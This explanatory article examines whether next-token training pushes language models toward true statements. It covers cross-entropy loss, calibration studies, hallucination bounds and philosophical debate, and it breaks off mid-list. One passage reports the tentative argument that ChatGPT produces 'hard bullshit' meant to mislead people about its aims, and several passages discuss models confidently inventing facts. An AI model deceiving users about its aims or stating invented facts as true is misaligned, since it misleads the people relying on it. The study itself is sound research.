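# Does next-token training give language models a tendency toward truth?

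## What a language model is trained to do, and what a tendency toward truth would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model to repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Nobody marks the sentences in that writing as true or false, and many are false. The finished models still answer many factual questions correctly.

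One explanation for language models' true statements is that most of their training text was accurate and they reproduce it. Another is that next-token training itself pushes a model toward true statements, at least under some conditions. That push might still operate on subjects where the training text is sparse or poor, whereas a model that only reproduces the text can be no more accurate than the text is.

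### Tokens and the probability of a text

The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are roughly words, while the German word *Trägheit* (inertia) takes three tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". If only four words could come next, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

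A model of next tokens is also a model of whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The autoregressive factorisation writes the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of "The square root of 4 is 2" is the probability of "The" at the start of a text, times the probability of "square" after "The", and so on up to "2". The factorisation is exact because it is an identity of probability theory.

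A sentence is true or false as a whole, but a single token often decides which. Changing "2" to "3" can make a true sentence false while leaving the probabilities of all the earlier tokens the same. And because no token's probability exceeds 1, adding words can only lower the product of these probabilities or leave it unchanged. A long, careful, true sentence will therefore usually have a lower probability than a short false one, so raw sentence probabilities are a poor measure of what a model "thinks" is true.

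### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicted, and that number is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a training text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its logarithm, and change the sign. Then average over positions:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

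Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers. In the example above, if the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states that, leaving the averaging aside, minimising this quantity amounts to choosing the parameters that make the whole training corpus most probable.

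Textbooks call the token that came next the "correct" one, which can mislead, because "correct" here means only that the writer wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the method needs no added labels because "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". If a web page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is the correct token on that page, and training on the page raises its probability in that context.

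During this training, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses, so the loss is never computed on a passage that the model wrote. Giving probability to an invented fact raises the loss only to the extent that it leaves less probability for the token that actually followed.

### Base models, post-training and decoding

A model that has had only next-token training is called a base model. It continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. In an early example given by Jurafsky and Martin, a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

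Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, for which the textbook lists three stages:

- Instruction tuning applies the same cross-entropy loss to a special collection of instructions and good responses.
- Preference alignment shows the model pairs of responses, one that a judge (a person or another model) chose and one that the judge rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen kind. The chosen response need not be true. In one published pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer asserts that in the US all processed, bottled foods are called smoothies.
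- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics, and rewards the attempts that come out right.

The last of these stages explicitly trains the model to be correct. An assistant's accuracy may therefore come from the later stages, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of next-token prediction. Base models provide cleaner evidence because they haven't gone through those stages.

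A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to produce text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would follow "So long and thanks for" about 8 times in 100. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling more like greedy decoding without changing the network. In the textbook's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95.

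### What is written and what is true

Much of the dispute about truth in language models concerns the difference between the probability that somebody writes a sentence and the probability that the sentence is true, which are easy to confuse. Next-token training teaches a model to estimate the first. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers often interpret this estimate as the probability of truth without justification.

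Wagner and Abend illustrate the gap with bananas. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Every sentence about a green banana in the training text may be accurate, but the frequency of such sentences is a poor guide to how often bananas are green. Wagner and Abend observe that the two probabilities would coincide only if the training text consisted solely of faithful reports of events, in the proportions in which the events occur.

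Their other example is a biased coin. Suppose, for illustration, that it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will write "heads" as often as people do in such contexts, which may be more than 60%. To be correct as often as possible, a model should write "heads" every time. Someone who wants to know the coin's bias needs the 60% figure, which neither model's probability for the word "heads" provides. Wagner and Abend conclude that one should have the model state the number in its output, though they grant that models do not always do this well.

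Calibration connects the two probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "A" or "B" can serve as the confidence. Free-form answers are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to one question, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. By this measure, they found that base models were well calibrated on question-answering tasks when the models answered directly, although no one had trained them to be.

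Calibration is a real link between next-token training and correctness, but a looser one than it may appear. A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time if its confidence is correspondingly low. Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct answer. It relates confidence to truth when answers are checked against a vetted key, but to what people write, errors included, when they are checked against the continuations in a corpus.

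### Four places where a tendency could lie

Truth here means agreement between a statement and the world. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from honesty, which is agreement between a statement and what the system believes. A checker can assess truthfulness by comparing the output with the facts, but needs some account of what a belief is in a neural network to assess honesty.

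The loss formula does not assign a lower value to a continuation because it is true. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes the objective as one that "carries no prior toward truth". People who defend a tendency toward truth can accept this, because they usually attribute the tendency to something other than the formula.

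People who say that next-token training tends toward truth may be referring to the model that minimises the loss. That model can have a property that isn't part of the loss, just as a soap bubble becomes round by minimising its surface area. The ideal minimiser reproduces the training distribution, the probabilities from which the corpus is a sample, so its truthfulness depends on what that distribution contains.

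Real networks have a limited number of parameters and have seen a limited amount of text, so they must fill gaps, and the way they fill them may favour truth or work against it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a training corpus without errors. A model that matched its distribution exactly would make no errors either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. They prove that well-trained base models should still produce certain kinds of error, especially on facts without a learnable pattern, such as people's birthdays.

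A model can also fill gaps with what sounds plausible instead of what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests for this by putting claims that are obviously true or false in the prompt, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then asking the model to judge claims that mislead intuition, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned "sounds true" from the examples would fail on the second set. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, and did not improve steadily. Which one a model follows can therefore depend on when its developers stop training.

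Finally, the tendency might lie in the decoded text. Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers about the Earth's shape match a 2022 survey of Americans, in which 80% said round, 10% said flat and 10% were not sure. Sampling from that model would produce a confident claim that the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. Always choosing the most likely answer (greedy decoding) would prevent this, but on a question where the most popular answer is wrong, it would make the model give the wrong answer every time instead of just frequently.

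A tendency toward truth is *principled* if it follows from the objective, perhaps together with modest assumptions about networks and text, rather than from a lucky choice of corpus. Evans and colleagues suggest giving more weight to textbooks and academic papers in the training text and less to unreliable sources. That may well produce a more truthful model, but the loss would be the same, and training with it on astrology books would produce a model that repeats astrology's claims. We can test whether a tendency is principled by holding the objective fixed and changing the text. If the tendency survives when errors in the corpus become more numerous or more systematic, that is some evidence that it comes from the objective.

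The difficult cases lie in between. For example, a tendency toward truth might depend on true statements fitting together better than false ones do. That would be a property of the text rather than the loss, but it might hold for nearly any large body of writing, so it would be odd to call it luck.

### The dispute

Van Roy (2023), a computer scientist at the Université catholique de Louvain, sets out the sceptical view in *ChatGPT and the concept of ‘truth’*, a note written for a forum on ChatGPT in higher education. Van Roy argues that the technology has no built-in notion of truth and does not acquire one through training. The truth of a statement, on this account, can only be settled relative to a model of the world that the statement is about, and a language model has no such model because it combines text by syntactic similarity and gives it no meaning. Van Roy concludes that every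 statement it outputs needs verification.

Evans and colleagues had taken a milder position two years earlier, that language modelling produces systems that are "*somewhat* truthful by default". They cited the results of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on a wide range of standardised tests. It answered 44% of questions correctly, well above chance, and its accuracy tended to be higher when its confidence was higher (a correlation of 0.81).

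Evans and colleagues did not expect next-token training alone to make models truthful enough. GPT-3 stated that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans use 10% of their brains. They distinguished these answers from its arithmetic mistakes. A larger model will probably correct the arithmetic, because a wrong sum is a poor prediction of text, but it should repeat the misconceptions just as readily, because they are good predictions. They called this argument speculative. They added that a model trained on human writing learns to write "I don't know" where people lack knowledge, rather than where the model itself does.

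The two positions are closer than they sound, since neither finds a preference for truth in the loss, but they disagree about the network. Both also include judgments of systems that are now old. Van Roy's verdict that ChatGPT is inadequate for any task in which truth matters was about the 2023 product. The claim about training doesn't depend on the product but on the premise that predicting text never requires a model of the world, which can be disputed and tested by experiment.

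Jurafsky and Martin list things a model can learn from predicting the next word, and their examples help show why it is hard to tell by intuition whether this training produces a tendency toward truth. A model learns some mathematics from completing "The square root of 4 is", but it also learns to associate professors with men from completing "The professor said that" when the next word is repeatedly "he".

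## Theory: what minimising the loss guarantees about truth

Suppose a model can represent any probability distribution, and its corpus is so large that the average loss equals the expected loss under the training distribution. The loss is then lowest only when the model's distribution matches the training distribution.

### The best model is a copy of the text

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of a text $x$ under the training distribution and $q(x)$ for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss per text is

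$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x) \log p(x)$ splits this into two parts:

$$L(q) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x), \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the training distribution, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot lower it. $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that comes from using $q$ when the text follows $p$. Because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$,

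$$-D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0$$

where the sums run over texts that have some probability under $p$. So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The model with the lowest possible loss gives every text the probability it has in the training distribution, and false texts are no exception.

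For example, suppose that 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital name Canberra, which is correct, and 30% name Sydney. The expected loss at that word, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), depends on the model's probability for Canberra as follows:

| Model's probability for Canberra | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |
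| 1.00 | infinite |

A model that matches the text's frequencies, 70% "Canberra" and 30% "Sydney", has an average loss of 0.611 nats, all of it entropy. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 is nearly always right about Australia, but its loss is more than twice as high, and higher than that of a model that gives each city 0.5. Its loss is high because 30% of the texts continue with "Sydney", and its loss on each of those is 4.6 nats.

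The model copies the frequencies in each context separately. Suppose half of these texts are reference works, of which 98% name Canberra, and half are casual posts, of which 42% do. A model that can distinguish them has an average loss of 0.389 instead of 0.611. It is more accurate on the reference works, where it gives Canberra a probability of 0.98, but less accurate on the casual posts, where it gives Sydney 0.58 and greedy decoding would now output the wrong city.

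### Exchanging true and false

We can reach the same conclusion by symmetry, without calculating the loss. Suppose we pair each true sentence with a false one and replace every sentence in the corpus with its partner. We also change the model so that it gives each sentence the probability it used to give the partner. The new model's loss on the new corpus is a sum of the same terms in a different order, so its value is unchanged. In the example, 70% of the texts now name Sydney, the best model gives Sydney a probability of 0.70, and the loss is still 0.611.

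Therefore no argument from the loss formula alone can show that training favours truth, because the same argument would show that training on the exchanged corpus favours falsehood.

The weak point in the symmetry argument is its assumption that the model can represent any distribution equally well. If the exchange is a consistent renaming, with "Canberra" and "Sydney" swapped everywhere, a real network should learn the new corpus about as easily as the old one. But if the exchange replaces every correct sum with an arbitrary wrong one, the sums no longer follow a rule, and the network must memorise them one by one. A tendency toward truth could come from that difference in difficulty, which depends on the regularities of the text and the limits of the network.

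### Errors from a corpus without errors

If every text in the corpus were true, a model that matched the corpus's distribution exactly would produce no falsehoods. But real models learn from finite samples, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint) proves that learning from finite samples is enough to produce errors.

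The theorem applies to a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training distribution contains only valid texts. The theorem puts a lower limit on err, the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.

Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that a model can avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting training texts at random. Such models estimate the training distribution poorly, so the theorem needs a term for how well the model fits that distribution.

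The proof turns the language model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half of the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the task is to mark each text as valid or not. The language model can do this with a simple rule: mark a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of texts that this rule marks wrongly. Then

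$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real texts above the threshold and the share of the model's own texts above it. Samples of both are enough to estimate it.

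The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in generation:

- It may mark an error as valid. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model must be giving this one more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- It may mark a valid text as an error, because the model gives that text too little probability. Up to $\delta$, the model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts below the threshold can take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, since each gets no more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest must fall on errors.

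The argument depends on $\delta$ being small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to $s$, at $s = 1$, equals $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not zero, slightly raising or lowering $s$ would therefore reduce the loss. Training should find such a simple improvement, so a model that has finished training should have a small $\delta$.

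The theorem thus predicts which errors are likely. Spelling follows patterns that a good classifier can learn, so the bound is close to zero, and base models do spell well. No classifier can beat guessing on birthdays absent from the corpus, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can approach one half and the error rate can approach 1.

A classifier can also fail because the model is of the wrong kind. An old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came earlier. If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The company's reasoning model R1 spelled the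 word out letter by letter and counted one.

Kalai and colleagues stress that the bound holds for any method that fits a probability distribution to text, including methods that don't generate text one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

The most quoted consequence concerns arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. In the formal version, each question has one correct answer drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. The corpus sometimes gives the answer and sometimes gives "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

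$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. Leaving the small terms aside, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

The model may perfectly remember the facts it saw only once. The number of these singletons matters because it can be used to estimate how much a sample has missed, by a method due to Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list. Likewise, a corpus with many birthdays mentioned only once must have missed many others, and a model that writes about birthdays as freely as the corpus does will have to invent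 those.

The small terms can substantially lower the guaranteed minimum error rate. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. With a hundred million training examples the third term is about 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum of about 18%. With one million examples the third term is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%. The 20% figure is therefore approximately right only for very large corpora, such as those used in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly the best possible, by describing an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

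The bound is uninformative for capitals of countries, because every capital appears many times and the singleton rate is zero. Any errors about Canberra, for example, must come from the text or the network. Published books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, since their titles are repeated in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors arise because the network stores titles less well than a database would. The theorem also assumes that each fact has a single wording and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail, and still more if the corpus contains errors, but the theorem does not quantify these additional errors.

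Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024, without prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) separates its claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its claim that the hallucination rate is about equal to the probability of facts missing from the corpus. The general form of the 2024 bound rules nothing out once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. To prevent this, Kalai and Vempala assumed that the unseen statements are effectively interchangeable.

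Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption suits birthdays but not science. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model has almost no chance of producing a truth that its corpus lacks. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the corpus makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that samples from the frontier can expect one hallucination per discovery. If the chance is 90%, it can expect one hallucination per nine discoveries.

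They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then counting how many proposals exactly matched results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In two families of models, training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more matches. A network trained to predict text can thus produce truths that its corpus did not contain. How many falsehoods it produces along with them depends not on the loss but on how far the subject's known facts constrain the unknown ones.

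### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2025 preprint that language models need not hallucinate. In the accompanying blog post, they list "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and answer, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* misreported the preprint as showing that language models will always hallucinate.

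Their example is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in its database, does sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but the theorem still holds because the program's $\delta$ is large, since it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the corpus. The theorem therefore implies that a model cannot both match the training distribution and avoid errors about things it could not have learned. Cross-entropy training pushes it toward matching the distribution.

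Adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not remove the conflict, since the theorem already allows for a corpus with many abstentions. As Evans and colleagues noted, a model learns to abstain where the writers lacked knowledge. An obituary writer knows the subject's date of birth, so a model trained on obituaries learns to state a date whether or not it has seen the correct one.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that good post-training should leave a model poorly calibrated in the narrow sense of $\delta$, meaning that its outputs poorly match how often texts of a certain kind occur in the training distribution. A model that abstains when unsure departs from that distribution, but its confidence in the answers it does give could still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training mainly because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

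### Learning from true statements alone

Next-token training never shows a model a sentence labelled "false". Some theorists have asked what could be learned in principle, with unlimited computation, from true statements only. They use a framework that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a language could be learned from examples. Here, the "language" is the set of all true statements. The learner knows a list of candidate sets, one of which is the correct set, and sees true statements one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses.

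In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program in this position can tell if a language model ever outputs a falsehood. The program can check whether any given statement is in any given candidate set, and whether the model can output it. It may change its verdict finitely many times, but must then settle permanently on the correct one.

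A toy case built on Gold's argument shows the difficulty. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true statements are either the numbers from 1 up to some limit or all the numbers. The language model can output every number. The adversary shows the detector the number 1 again and again. Since 1 may be the only true statement, the detector must at some point declare that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds 2, waits for the detector to declare a hallucination on that evidence, adds 3, and continues this way forever. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector declares infinitely many times that it does.

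Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible exactly when the learner could work out which candidate set is the truth. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can do this only for a very limited range of lists of candidate sets. But with labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable list (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), because any false statement the model can output will eventually appear with the label "false". The detector only has to check whether the model can output any statement with that label.

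These results concern what happens eventually and give no number of labels that would be enough. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open whether detection would still work if some labels were wrong. Real text contains some of the labels that the framework assumes are missing, because writers correct each other and call claims myths. Still, the theorem shows that a corpus of only true statements, however large, need not be enough to identify falsehoods.

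### Validity and breadth

Producing true statements is easier than recognising all false ones. In the same framework, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable list of candidate sets, an algorithm can eventually output only new, true statements. As *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, the algorithm moves to ever more restrictive candidate sets, which keeps its output valid but may confine it to a tiny part of the truth.

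Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that the caution is necessary if breadth means being able to produce every true statement not yet seen. If a learner could not identify the truth from a list of candidates, no generator that works token by token can have both validity and full breadth for that list. This is because one can compute whether such a generator can output a given sentence. If its possible outputs were exactly the unseen truths, a learner could use it to rule out the candidate sets that are too large, and so identify the truth after all. The result still holds if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of true statements, at least for generators whose range of outputs eventually stops changing. If the training data also includes false statements labelled as false, validity and full breadth are compatible for every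 countable list.

Later work has made this trade-off look milder. It puts the true statements in a fixed order and measures what share of the first $n$ the algorithm ever outputs, as $n$ grows, instead of requiring all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may cover a share that shrinks to zero. The first guarantee above zero was 1/8, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that algorithms can always achieve 1/2 while remaining valid. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat the examples it has seen, and those may make up the other half. The conflict returns if breadth must hold in every long stretch of the ordering, not just on average.

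Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study algorithms that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. Allowing these errors doesn't improve validity for countable lists, because error-free generation is already possible. But it does help with some uncountable collections. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but not at any lower rate.

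The impossibility results therefore depend heavily on requiring complete coverage, and do not show that a model with a wide range must make errors often. The positive results do not show that next-token training finds the valid algorithms, which were designed for the purpose and have little in common with minimising a loss.

### What the loss does deliver

Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence by the share of its sampled answers that agree in meaning. They use reasoning similar to the argument that $\delta$ must be small to explain why base models are calibrated by this measure. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers to a question agree, the majority answer is correct only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by giving somewhat less probability to every wording of the majority answer in such cases. Training should already have made such an easy improvement.

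The explanation has three steps, with different degrees of support:

- A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of that kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
- Training finds every adjustment that is easy for the network to learn. This is an assumption, backed by proofs of weaker statements.
- The adjustment is easy to learn if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. Otherwise it couldn't know which first words to make less likely. For this step they prove that a small addition to the network could represent the adjustment, though not that training would find it.

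From this they predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, and that calibration might fail after post-training or when a model reasons step by step before answering. They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question.

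Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. This fits the theory, which does not depend on a model's size or ability. Instruction-trained models were often overconfident. In one comparison, which followed Mistral-7B through its later training, fine-tuning on example responses, which uses the cross-entropy loss, largely preserved calibration, while training on preferences between pairs of answers damaged it badly. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

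As predicted, step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of samples giving that answer was lower than its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated when the add-on succeeded, but calibration was poor when it failed, as it did with step-by-step reasoning.

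This is the strongest positive result about truth derived from the loss, but it is about confidence, not accuracy. A model that is right on 75% of questions and has 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Real models do better than that, but filtering out their errors still removes many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with a 25% error rate and the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding the less confident answers requires discarding 52% of the correct ones.

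The guarantee also depends on the training text, because the theory strictly covers only questions from the training distribution, with the answers found there. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to quiz and mathematics questions on the reasonable assumption that a large corpus contains many similar ones, mostly with correct answers. They do not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. If most people who answer a question make the same mistake, a model that copies them will confidently give the same wrong answer.

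## Arguments about whether good prediction requires tracking truth

A model that minimises the loss reproduces the frequencies of its training text, including its errors. This doesn't explain how a network learns to match those frequencies so well, or settle whether it must learn facts about the world to do so.

Here, a system *tracks* a fact if something in the system would have been different had the fact been different. A thermometer tracks the temperature without having any attitude toward it. Tracking a fact is not the same as stating it, since people who lie consistently about their age have to keep track of their real age.

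### The argument from indifference

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar opposes the truth while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who announces that the people make this town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is so. The argument runs roughly as follows:

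1. An utterance is bullshit if its producer is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT's developers designed it to produce text that resembles human text, not to convey truths.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they follow its design, so they concern sounding convincing.
4. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, and its output is bullshit even when it is correct.

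Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound knowledgeable. Soft bullshit is produced without that intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They argue more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind, because developers selected it for seeming like a normal conversation partner, and some theories of mind treat selection for a function as a source of something like intention. They grant that these theories are controversial.

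Hicks and colleagues argue that the system does not care about truth, but this does not mean that its output is mostly false. They observe that if people are right more often than chance, true sentences will be more likely continuations than false ones, and the system may then be right more often than chance too. They add that the same holds for human bullshitters. Someone could therefore accept every premise of their argument and still believe that next-token training produces mostly true statements.

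Fisher doubts that a machine without a mind can be indifferent to truth. Wind in the trees may make the sound "shhh", but it has not told anyone to be quiet, and a system without intentions may likewise not be saying anything. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a blog post, also objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. Fisher instead defines "mindless bullshitting" by procedure, as answering a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed the answer for truth or falsity. On this definition, unconstrained next-word generation is bullshitting, but a system can stop by checking its draft against other sources or by passing a calculation to a calculator program. The check does not have to succeed or use good sources.

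In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It gave an invented account of a garden party in 1992. In November, it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher notes that other users still got false accounts, so the change may not have been stable.

Fisher's definition assumes that next-word generation includes no assessment of truth, though Fisher adds "as far as we know". Whether the network makes such an assessment internally is in dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already addressed this question in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, replying to similar arguments. Bender and colleagues had called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Shanahan had argued that a bare model only predicts which words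 follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that the model's task is to predict words, but they deny that this makes it insensitive to truth. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs are how the investor makes a profit.

The same reply applies to the bullshit argument, which infers from how models are designed that they are indifferent to truth. An objective that makes no reference to truth can produce a system that is sensitive to it, if that sensitivity helps the system meet the objective. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, likewise reject the claim that models cannot represent the world because their developers trained them only to predict the next word. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job,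 Not Its Species* argues that the emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels of description, because at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, people are also predictors of their next sensory input.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher's reply and two others do not fully answer the argument on its own terms. Routledge instead objects that the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. This objection draws on philosophical accounts of artefact function, which bear on premise 2. That premise is also less accurate than it was, because post-training now often rewards correct answers, but it still fairly describes how developers train a base model.

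The reply from indifferent objectives shows only that truth-tracking is possible. Showing that it is likely requires a reason why knowing the facts would improve a model's predictions.

### Facts as causes of text

One such reason is that facts cause much of what people write. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, was arguing about intelligence, not truth. The question was whether a model trained on human text must stop improving at the human level. But the reasoning carries over:

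1. Training rewards any change in the network that improves its predictions.
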